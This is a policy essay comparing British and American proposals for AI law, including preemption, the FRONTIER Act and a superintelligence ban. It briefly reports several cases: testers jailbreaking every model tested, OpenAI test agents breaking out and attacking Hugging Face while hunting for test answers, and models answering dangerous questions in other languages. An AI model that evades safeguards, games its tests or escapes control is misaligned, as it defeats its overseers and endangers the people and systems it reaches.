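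Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, criticised the plan in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on 29 October 2025 (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The government had described the scope of its bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Birtwistle expected the law to be too narrow to provide any meaningful way to manage the effects of even recent systems such as ChatGPT. The consultation on the bill was also late, and he had heard that it would slip into 2026.

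A bill covering only future models would not help our loan applicant, whose score probably came from ordinary software. It might also fail the second test, because if the pathogen model were already on sale when the law took effect, its developer could argue that the law didn't cover it.

Birtwistle's larger complaint was that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". Outside fields with a strong safety tradition, such as medicine, very few rules apply to developing, hosting, selling or buying an AI system. No regulator covers recruitment or employment as a whole, or large parts of the public sector such as benefits and tax. If a biased CV scanner rejected a woman's job application, she could bring a discrimination claim herself, but no regulator is responsible for inspecting the scanner.

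He added that the government had narrowed AISI's work when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, and had dropped algorithmic bias from its stated agenda. So the one public body with the skills to examine large models had less reason to look for harms that a narrow bill would also leave out.

This evidence shows fairly convincingly that a narrow bill would not be enough, but not that a single wide bill is needed. Parliament could give an employment regulator power over CV scanners in one act and regulate frontier models in another. However, Birtwistle suggested learning from the EU's comprehensive law and from safety-critical industries, where a company must show that a product is safe before using it.

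### The minister's evidence

By February 2026 the UK government had shifted from defending a narrow bill towards defending existing law. Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers were already subject to data protection and equality law. He argued that it made no difference whether a company used AI or linear regression, a simple statistical method for fitting a line to data (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)).

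This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because the applicant's loss would be the same if the agency had made its mistake in a spreadsheet. It would be odd for her rights to depend on how sophisticated the software was. A general AI act can make them depend on this, because it has to define AI and then give extra protection only to people affected by systems that meet the definition.

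But the argument works only if existing law covers the harm, and Narayan couldn't show that it did. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs another parliamentary committee, asked whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. He replied that he had seen no single analysis covering all of AI. The government had instead looked at particular harms. It had found, for example, that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and it was seeking powers to bring them in. When Onwurah asked about other sectors, he agreed that he was confident mainly about his own department.

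Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system before anyone used it. Narayan's main example was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions. Those conditions apply in advance, but a company judges its own compliance and doesn't need official approval for the system. Narayan accepted that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release.

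When Lord Murray asked about remedies, Narayan listed claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs), complaints to the data protection regulator, procedures under online safety law, and employment claims. He acknowledged that some routes worked much better than others and worried that wrongdoers would automate faster than regulators could expand. The applicant could use the data protection route, but she would first have to suspect that software was involved.

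Narayan saw no reason to give AISI statutory powers over frontier models, though he promised to keep the question under review. Companies already let AISI examine their models before release, and he described this access as unmatched anywhere. His argument has some merit, because compulsion might make companies less open with an institute they now treat as a partner.

Onwurah reminded him that, in a December 2025 report, testers had got around the safeguards of every system they tested by "jailbreaking" it, or finding inputs that make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent. AISI can tell a developer about such a weakness and help fix it, but it has no power to stop the company with the pathogen model from releasing that model anyway.

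### What the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions on 14 September 2026, after receiving over 70 written submissions and holding ten oral evidence sessions. Its members come from both houses and several parties. The committee described prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It wanted a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counted 20 recommendations.

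Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, went further in its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), and claimed that no country had an approach to AI legislation that was fit for purpose. That is a sweeping judgement on the EU, whose law the committee's proposals resemble in several ways, including their graded levels of risk.

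The recommended individual rights would go beyond the EU's. According to Mondaq, organisations would have to tell people when AI is used in ways that significantly affect them. Developers would have to give deployers enough information to check a system properly. The new body would be the central place to raise concerns and could order remedies in individual cases without exposing people to prohibitive costs.

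If a bill put this into law, our applicant would learn from the bank that software had scored her. She could complain to one body even if she didn't know whether the bank or the agency had made the mistake, and that body could order them to correct the file and reconsider the loan. The bill would then include all six parts of an enforceable right, but it would still have to settle what counts as a significant effect, whether the body could award money, and how long it could take. The case of CK, who waited years for an explanation of a refused phone contract, shows how much the time limit matters.

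One of the most useful proposals for her needs no AI bill. The committee asked ministers to use their existing powers under the UK GDPR to make clear that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself count as meaningful human involvement. Ministers could therefore use regulations to address the problem of a reviewer who approves every score, perhaps within months, while Parliament was still debating the rest.

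The committee also wanted to ban some uses of AI after a public consultation on the details. The uses it considered banning included subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data.

### Prior approval and the power to withdraw a system

Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. This is stricter than the EU's approach, which lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves. Prior approval would protect people even if they never complain.

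The regulator would also need a large staff. If 2,000 systems a year required approval and each took ten working days to examine, it would need about 90 full-time assessors for this task alone, assuming each worked 220 days a year. With too few assessors, it would either delay harmless products or approve systems after only glancing at the paperwork.

Software also changes after approval. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary from the law firm Brabners, point out that companies regularly update AI systems and never really release a final version. If the regulator approves a scoring system in January and its maker retrains it in March, the system in use is no longer the one the regulator approved. A bill would need to specify which changes are large enough to require a new examination, because approving every update would be unworkable and ignoring updates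 would make the first approval nearly worthless.

The new body could prohibit a model's launch or order its withdrawal from the market if it found unacceptable risks. AISI would have a basis in statute, and developers of powerful models would have to submit them to it for testing. In the pathogen example, the company would have to hand over its model before release, AISI would find out what the model could do, and the regulator could block the release. Nobody would need to show that an attack was imminent, as an official might have to under the American FRONTIER Act.

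However, "unacceptable" is a loose standard for such a strong power. The committee's main concern was human rights, and a regulator could reasonably find a risk unacceptable because of discrimination, surveillance or mass death, each of which would need different evidence. A bill could set a separate test for each, but its drafters would then have to decide what probability of disaster justifies blocking a model, which the committee's proposals leave open.

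The power to block and withdraw also applies to launch and deployment. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. But OpenAI was still testing the agents involved, so the committee's regulator might not have been able to intervene.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

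The committee's list of possible prohibitions partly fills this gap because it includes developing very powerful systems that may be able to evade effective human control. The committee's examples are artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. A ban on development would apply before release, so it could cover a company's internal work.

The main difficulty is knowing when a developer has broken the ban. A company can't test whether a system evades human control until it has built something close to such a system. If "may" has its ordinary meaning, the ban could already cover some existing models, including agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's test. If the law instead required proof that a system could escape control permanently, the proof might come too late to be useful.

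A separate bill tries to solve this problem by monitoring and restricting the "precursors" of superintelligence as well as banning superintelligence itself. Sobel was due to propose it in the Commons on 8 September, six days before his committee reported, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the campaign group wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The bill's definition of superintelligence, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes in part, depends on whether a system could displace, subvert or get around the human authorities responsible for it. Breaking the ban could lead to large fines or imprisonment.

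Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill, one the government has not sponsored. MLex notes that such bills usually fail and often serve to raise awareness. But the bill shows how the ban could stand alone, since the ban and the committee's rules on loans and hiring don't depend on each other.

Britain could enforce a ban only against work within its jurisdiction. The ban would affect Google DeepMind, whose London staff work on Google's Gemini models, but most frontier companies train their models elsewhere. The bill would therefore also require the government to seek an international agreement.

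### The regulators' objection

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, gave the committee a less alarming account than the committee itself adopted. The ICO accepted that AI raised complex privacy problems but did not consider them "insurmountable under the current legislation", Mondaq reports.

The ICO is well placed to judge data protection law, which already covers the agency's mistaken file and the scoring of our applicant, whatever kind of software produced the score. But the ICO was speaking only about privacy and data protection. It has no special authority on whether the same law would deal with a model that helps to make a pathogen, where personal data may not be involved, so the committee could accept the ICO's whole statement and still find a gap.

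Regulators also told the committee on 4 February 2026 that legal powers alone would not solve the problem. They wanted more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none deals only with AI. A new AI regulator could coordinate the existing ones, or compete with them for the few engineers willing to work on a public salary. Ludlam and colleagues add that a central body might lack the specialist knowledge needed in health care or legal services.

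The regulators' view is most persuasive where they have a power but lack the staff to use it. It is weaker on requiring approval before a release or blocking one, since the committee found that regulators had no power to do either. More money would not give an official the legal power to act on AISI's test results.

### A second committee and the government's silence

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, argues that safeguards would give businesses the confidence to adopt AI, and calculates that adoption could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

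Its proposals are narrower on individual rights and much more detailed on frontier models. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether its models met it. The committee therefore wants guaranteed access for independent evaluators and a regulator that can intervene during training and testing.

| British proposal | Present harms | The most capable models |
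|---|---|---|
| Government's plan of 2024 | Left to existing law | Binding rules for future models; no bill published by the end of November 2026 |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Notice, bans on some uses, prior approval, individual remedies | Compulsory testing by AISI; power to block or withdraw; ban on developing superintelligence |
| Business committee | Clearer liability and routes to redress | Power to pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment or suspend a service |
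| Sobel's private member's bill | Not covered | Criminal ban on superintelligence, with limits on its precursors |

The business committee's proposed regulator is the only one in the table that could clearly have paused OpenAI's exercise before the agents reached Hugging Face, if the exercise had taken place in Britain and somebody had seen the danger. The committee wants to keep the regulator separate from AISI. AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits. AISI could then report a danger without having to defend an order against the developer. But involving three bodies could slow a decision, and a bill would need to say which of them acts when there are only hours to spare.

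Our applicant would gain less from the business committee's bill. Clearer liability might help her identify whom to sue, but the main proposals concern high-risk systems and their developers, and include no general duty to tell her that software scored her. Each committee is strongest where the other has said least, so a government that wanted a single statute could combine much of their work.

The government had two months, until 14 November 2026, to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but it missed the deadline. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* said the date had passed "with no commitments". Sobel had already criticised ministers for a lack of urgency and a wait-and-see policy, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

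Campaigners and academics then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December. They asked for duties throughout the AI supply chain, bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator. They did not mention AISI or superintelligence in their minimum demands. Some supporters of the committee's report, then, regard its rights proposals as the essential part.

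In February, Narayan had welcomed a shift in international discussion from what he called "super long-term risk" towards the harms people were experiencing. Burnham focused on catastrophic risks. On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he considered a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response: an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, a new Cabinet committee, and another £500 million for work that included testing frontier models and cyber defence.

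Burnham did not promise an AI bill, narrow or broad, in the announcement. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so the institute's access would remain voluntary. The only bill he promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services such as hospitals and power companies and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those duties would fall mainly on the organisations that an AI agent might attack, rather than the company that built it.

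## Separate laws and the preemption bargain in the United States

Britain has put off choosing between one AI bill and several. American states that regulate AI have mostly passed several narrow laws, and Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over how many of them a federal act should override. Even a federal act that concerns only catastrophic risk could affect a rejected job applicant's rights by overriding state laws.

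### California's separate laws

California addresses catastrophic risk in SB 53 and present harms in other laws. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. An operator must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher.

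AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, to publish a high-level summary of their training data. SB 942 requires the largest providers to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate.

Workplace decisions fall mainly under regulations that two agencies wrote under older laws. The Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to software that makes a hiring decision or helps a person make one. The privacy agency's rules, which bind employers from January 2027, require notice and sometimes a chance to opt out, but only if the software fully or substantially replaces human judgement.

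The civil rights rules and the privacy rules may both protect a job applicant whom software rejects, but they define the software differently. If a manager briefly reviews and confirms each rejection, the civil rights rules still apply, but the employer can argue that the privacy rules don't. The applicant would take a discrimination claim to one agency or a court, and a complaint about missing notice to a different agency.

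A large developer has a similar problem if it offers a companion chatbot built on its own frontier model. All four statutes may bind it, and each has its own test of coverage: training compute for SB 53, social capability for SB 243, availability to Californians for AB 2013, and more than a million monthly users for SB 942. These duties overlap but rarely conflict, because a company can publish both a safety framework and a training-data summary.

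The gaps between these laws matter more. Suppose an AI agent misunderstands an instruction and empties 10,000 bank accounts of $5,000 each. The loss is $50 million, a twentieth of SB 53's threshold for property damage, and nobody is hurt. Laws on companion chatbots and automated hiring wouldn't apply either. The victims would have to rely on banking rules, contract law and negligence law, and no AI statute would have required the developer to test for this danger.

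Our loan applicant is better off because an old law on one sector, rather than any AI law, gives her most of the six parts of an enforceable right. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and credit agencies hold, since federal statutes cover it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the bank must tell her that it refused her because of a credit report, and the agency must investigate when she disputes the previous occupant's debts. She can sue the agency if it fails to investigate, but generally only regulators can enforce the bank's duty to notify her.

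Separate bills also let a governor sign some and veto others. In the autumn of 2025, Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 about two weeks apart, and vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. If one bill had contained all three measures, he would have had to sign or veto them together.

### Connecticut's SB 5 and Utah's HB 286

Connecticut passed a broader law, SB 5, in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asked Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to veto it, arguing that it risked a "fragmented regulatory environment" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but he signed it.

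A broad act could cover chatbots, hiring and deepfakes and still give officials no powers to use against the company with the pathogen model. In July 2026, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan named three state laws on frontier safety, from California, New York and Illinois. *Congress Should Do Something*, a LawAI analysis (Bullock, 2026), names the same three. Connecticut's SB 5 is on neither list, which suggests that it mainly addresses present harms and lacks comparable duties to publish a safety framework, report incidents or undergo audits. This evidence is indirect, and SB 5 could still contain narrower provisions on frontier models, such as whistleblower protections.

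A failed Utah bill, HB 286, combined the two subjects more clearly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a public safety plan. Those with a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have given employees who blew the whistle a right to sue, but a child harmed by the chatbot would have needed another law to bring a claim.

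Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and a Utah House committee approved it without dissent. But on 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

### How preemption links the two aims

The White House opposed Utah's bill because it wanted one national standard. A federal act can preempt state laws on harms that it does not itself address. For example, Congress could pass an act on pathogens and cyberattacks that also cancels a state's rules on biased hiring software.

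This allows a political bargain in which developers accept federal duties on catastrophic risk and, in return, no longer have to follow some state laws. If the federal act displaces only state laws on catastrophic risk, the public exchanges one form of protection against that risk for another. If it also displaces other state laws, the people those laws protected may get nothing in return.

The earliest attempts to preempt state AI laws offered very little in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, President Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order in December directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI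 laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission lacked that authority too. The administration can sue states, withhold some money and send letters discouraging state laws, but it needs Congress for a dependable national standard.

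### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered a much more serious exchange on 4 June 2026 in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and created a system of licensed auditors. In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still have enforced laws of general application and rules on what happens after a model's deployment.

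Readers disagreed about which state laws the draft would preempt. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office named California's AB 2013 and part of SB 942, and said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the law firm DLA Piper thought that laws on companion chatbots would survive.

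Bullock expected the bar on state laws to reach further. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it, setting training objectives and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. He argued that courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, whose operations federal law stopped states from regulating.

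On the same reasoning, a law that prohibits chatbots from discussing self-harm with children might count as regulating development if the operator can comply only by retraining the model. Bullock put Idaho's law on conversational AI in this uncertain category. He was nearly sure that the draft would displace a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and Colorado's new law on high-risk decisions. None of those laws is about catastrophic risk, and the draft contained no equivalent protection for most of the people they cover.

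LawAI's Bullock called the draft's federal framework the best yet proposed, but judged the whole draft worse than nothing unless Congress narrowed its preemption. Under Illinois's law, for example, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licences. He also noted that xAI complies with California's transparency law by publishing a very bare safety framework, whereas the draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards. He would accept a "one-to-one" exchange, in which each federal rule displaced only state rules on the same subject, such as auditing.

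The draft also failed as a single bill. It would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills so each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, and introduced the frontier rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September, none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

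### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is much closer to the exchange Bullock wanted. Section 9(b) of the July text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

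Section 9(c) lists what states may still do. They may:

- enforce general laws that don't target AI developers
- regulate deployers and users through consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and other laws
- protect minors from harms that arise from the use of AI, including sexual content and the promotion of self-harm
- set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI

The exception for minors removes one of the June draft's biggest problems. A state could require an operator to protect children from discussions of self-harm even if the developer had to retrain the model to comply. But the exception does not cover equally vulnerable adults. To avoid preemption, a state rule protecting them would have to count as a general law or a rule on deployment, or fall outside the three areas.

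Most adult protections should easily fall outside those areas, because the clauses on transparency and audits are limited to catastrophic risk. The incident clause is broader. It covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure, whether or not the incident is catastrophic. The bill also defines a developer as anyone who builds an AI model, with no minimum size.

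Suppose a state requires small companies that sell chatbots for adults to report every serious failure of their suicide protections. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act might cancel that duty, and no federal duty would replace it, because the Act's reporting rules apply only above 10^26 operations. The clause's heading refers to "frontier" incidents, so a court might read the clause more narrowly. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

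The July text also has no expiry date. Section 9 would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but would do so until Congress changed it. The June draft had a three-year limit, which Fiefia criticised when he told a panel on 1 December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### A state duty to test for bias

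Much depends on whom a state requires to test a model for bias, and when. Suppose a state wants to prevent lenders' software from wrongly refusing people in one ethnic group more often than others. It could require either the lender or the company that makes the software to test it.

A state that requires the bank to test software it has bought is regulating use. The June draft would have left that duty in place, and so would Section 9. The bank could comply by testing the scores, changing its cut-off or buying a different product. But if the state set a standard that no available product could meet without retraining, the software's maker could have used the pork case to argue that the June draft barred the rule.

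A duty on the maker to test its model before selling it looks like regulation of development, because it applies before deployment and the June draft's definition specifically included some testing at that stage. The draft would therefore probably have displaced this duty, leaving the bank to find a bias that the maker was better placed to detect.

Section 9 should produce a different answer. Biased lending doesn't meet the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk, so a duty to test for bias falls outside the bill's rules on transparency and audits. A state needs the exception for laws on deployment only if the ban covers its law. The maker could point out that this exception applies only if the state places no duties on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release", but that condition doesn't extend the ban to more laws.

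| State duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank tests software it has bought | Survives, unless only retraining can satisfy it | Survives | Survives |
| The maker tests its model for bias before release | Probably displaced | Probably survives | Survives |
| The maker reports biased results to the state after release | Probably survives | Uncertain | Should survive |
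| A frontier developer publishes a catastrophic-risk framework | Displaced | Displaced | Survives if more protective than federal law |

A bank that builds its own scoring model would be both a developer and a deployer. Under the June draft, it could have argued that a rule requiring tests before use regulated its development work. Two banks with the same refusal rates could then have had different duties, depending on whether they bought or built their scoring models.

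### Trahan's federal floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that replaced its preemption clause with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override only state laws that are less protective. It would probably override California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, for example, because the July bill's deadline is 72 hours. A state that required reports within 24 hours could keep its rule.

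Laws are harder to compare when they differ in more than one respect. Suppose the federal act requires a brief report within 72 hours and a state requires a full technical account within five days. The state's report arrives later but gives officials more information. Someone must decide whether the state law is "more protective", and whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time. If Congress doesn't specify, developers and states will probably litigate the question.

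According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her office had released no bill text by 29 November, but the revised bill was before Congress by 4 December.

### What each side wants

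CCIA's main argument for a national standard is cost. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. CCIA assumed the size of that effect, and no independent body has confirmed it. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law.

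CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has a better argument about conflicting rules. On the December panel, he pointed to laws that require a company to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. A company could follow the strictest state law everywhere if the laws differed only in strictness, but not if obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Schruers also said that small businesses may leave a state if compliance becomes too difficult.

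Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflict between federal and state law to the ordinary rules of preemption. This addresses only part of Schruers's concern, because he is also worried about conflicts between states, which those rules don't resolve. Under a federal floor, two incompatible state laws could both survive because both were stricter than the federal one.

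State legislators object mainly to losing the power to respond to new harms. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year bar, warning that technology companies would "weaponize" it in court. Fiefia, who signed, would let states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Section 9 is meant to divide authority in much the same way, but it would also cancel the safety plans for frontier models that Fiefia proposed in Utah.

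The White House has asked for more preemption than any of these compromises offers. In its framework of 20 March 2026, it sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers welcomed the framework's urgency, while EPIC called it "light on protection". A federal floor would be a national standard only in the weak sense that the same minimum rules would apply in every state.

### Federal attempts at breadth

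Some members of Congress have tried to offer protection against present harms in the same package. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a discussion draft in March 2026 that combines a duty of care for AI developers with protections for children online, limits on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, and a right to sue over defective AI products. It would also require large frontier developers to manage and report catastrophic risks. The draft would override state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models and on digital copies.

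Blackburn's draft comes about as close to a single statute as any federal proposal, because it contains both private claims and duties concerning catastrophic risks. It also makes the preemption bargain easier to defend, since people would get federal rights to replace some of the state rights they lost. But it serves some victims better than others. A singer whose voice a company copies would have a claim designed for that harm, while our loan applicant would have to show that the scoring software was a defective product.

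Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, took a different approach in July 2026 with a framework of several bills. Crowell & Moring describes a SAFE AI Act, apparently separate from the House draft of the same name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead AI model testing. The act would also ban software meant to get around the models' safety controls. To address present harms, Warner proposed a fund to retrain workers and a bill that would require AI agents to act in consumers' best interests and protect their personal information.

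Warner's framework covers both aims, but a future Congress could pass the testing bill and drop the workers' fund. None of the elements that Crowell & Moring describe would give a rejected job applicant a new legal claim.

The framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, would require developers to report serious safety and security incidents promptly. These include loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and AI systems that unsafely improve themselves. They also include failures of critical safeguards, which could cover a chatbot that stops filtering sexual content as well as a model that stops refusing questions about pathogens. Reporting could help officials address both kinds of harm, but a person harmed by the chatbot would still need a right of her own, which the reporting duty doesn't provide.

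The June draft also dealt with education, the workforce and cybersecurity, and would have increased penalties for AI-enabled fraud. These provisions created few rights that could replace the state laws the draft would have displaced. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave nothing in return. Her last point is unfair given the draft's rules on frontier models, but reasonable on child safety and civil rights.

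### Prospects after the November elections

The elections of 3 November weakened the case for a ceiling in the House, where Democrats will have at least 259 seats from January 2027. Ted Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post in the party's House leadership, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast. He is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a federal floor. Earlier in the year, he and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

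Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they can't make it law alone. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes. A bill with a federal floor would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto, and it would not give him the uniform standard he has demanded.

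This may explain why the December panel was cautious. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

The states may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. If states passed more laws, companies would have a stronger reason to seek a federal deal and might accept more duties to get one.

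Fiefia, who unseated an incumbent state senator in June, plans to bring back his Utah bill in the coming session. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's July text, the exception for minors should protect his child protection plan, but Section 9(b) would cancel most of the duties on catastrophic risk. Under Trahan's floor, those duties could survive where they were stricter than federal law, though the 15-day incident-reporting deadline in Fiefia's 2026 bill probably would not.

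## The case for a single statute

Fiefia's Utah bill combines rules for frontier models with protection for children. Supporters of such combinations can defend them with an argument in five premises:

1. Present harms and catastrophic risks have many of the same causes.
2. The same legal instruments therefore work against both.
3. Present harms can add up to a catastrophe.
4. Human-rights law already obliges governments to protect people from catastrophes as well as from discrimination.
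5. People who disagree about which danger matters most can still agree on the text of a law.

The conclusion is that a legislature should address present harms and catastrophic risks in one act. Different writers have defended different premises of this argument, and most called for cooperation or particular rules, not a single statute.

### Premise 1: the harms share causes

The closest parallel between the two kinds of harm is technical. Developers train a model by rewarding some results over others, and the reward may not match what they want, a problem researchers call goal misspecification. A hiring model that learns to predict whom managers used to hire will learn their prejudices too. An agent that learns to score well on tests may learn to look for the answers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting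 Present and Future Harms*, a one-page 2023 paper, suggests that rules on training data could reduce both goal misspecification and algorithmic bias.

Responsibility for both kinds of harm is also unclear, for similar reasons. A hiring tool often involves three companies: the developer of the underlying model, the vendor that turns the model into a product, and the employer. If the tool discriminates, the employer can say it doesn't understand the software, the vendor can say it didn't train the model, and the developer can say its terms of use forbid discrimination. If the vendor instead sells AI agents, and a customer's agent breaks into a hospital's network, all three companies can make similar excuses. The AI Now Institute, which works mainly on present harms, objected that a standard disclaimer could leave sole responsibility with downstream companies that can't reduce all the risks.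 The Center for AI Safety, which works mainly on extreme risks, quotes this objection with approval.

Companies that rush to market often test poorly. A hiring-tool vendor or a frontier developer that spends an extra six months on tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. To avoid that, the vendor may check only how often its tool agrees with human recruiters, and miss that most of its mistakes affect one group. The developer may check only whether its model refuses dangerous questions in English, and miss that it answers them in another language.

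But some causes look more alike than they are. Opacity, for instance, can mean that a company keeps its method secret or that nobody fully understands the system. Dun & Bradstreet kept its scoring method secret from CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract, but the company could look the method up, and a court could make it explain. A frontier model has billions of parameters, and even its developer can't fully work out from them why it gave an answer or what else it can do, so a court order couldn't produce a full explanation.

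Other harms have none of the shared causes. The agency that mixed up our loan applicant with a previous occupant of her flat made a mistake a clerk could have made in 1975, and the pathogen model is dangerous because it does what its user asks.

Supporters can reply that they need only a substantial overlap, and that it grows as more hiring and lending products run on frontier models. If one model ranks job applicants and can also guide someone through making a pathogen, hurried testing by its developer affects both dangers. This reply is fair, but it limits the premise to harms from general-purpose models. Many present harms come from simpler software, such as a formula a bank uses to score applicants, and that bank has little in common with a frontier developer.

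### Premise 2: the same instruments serve both aims

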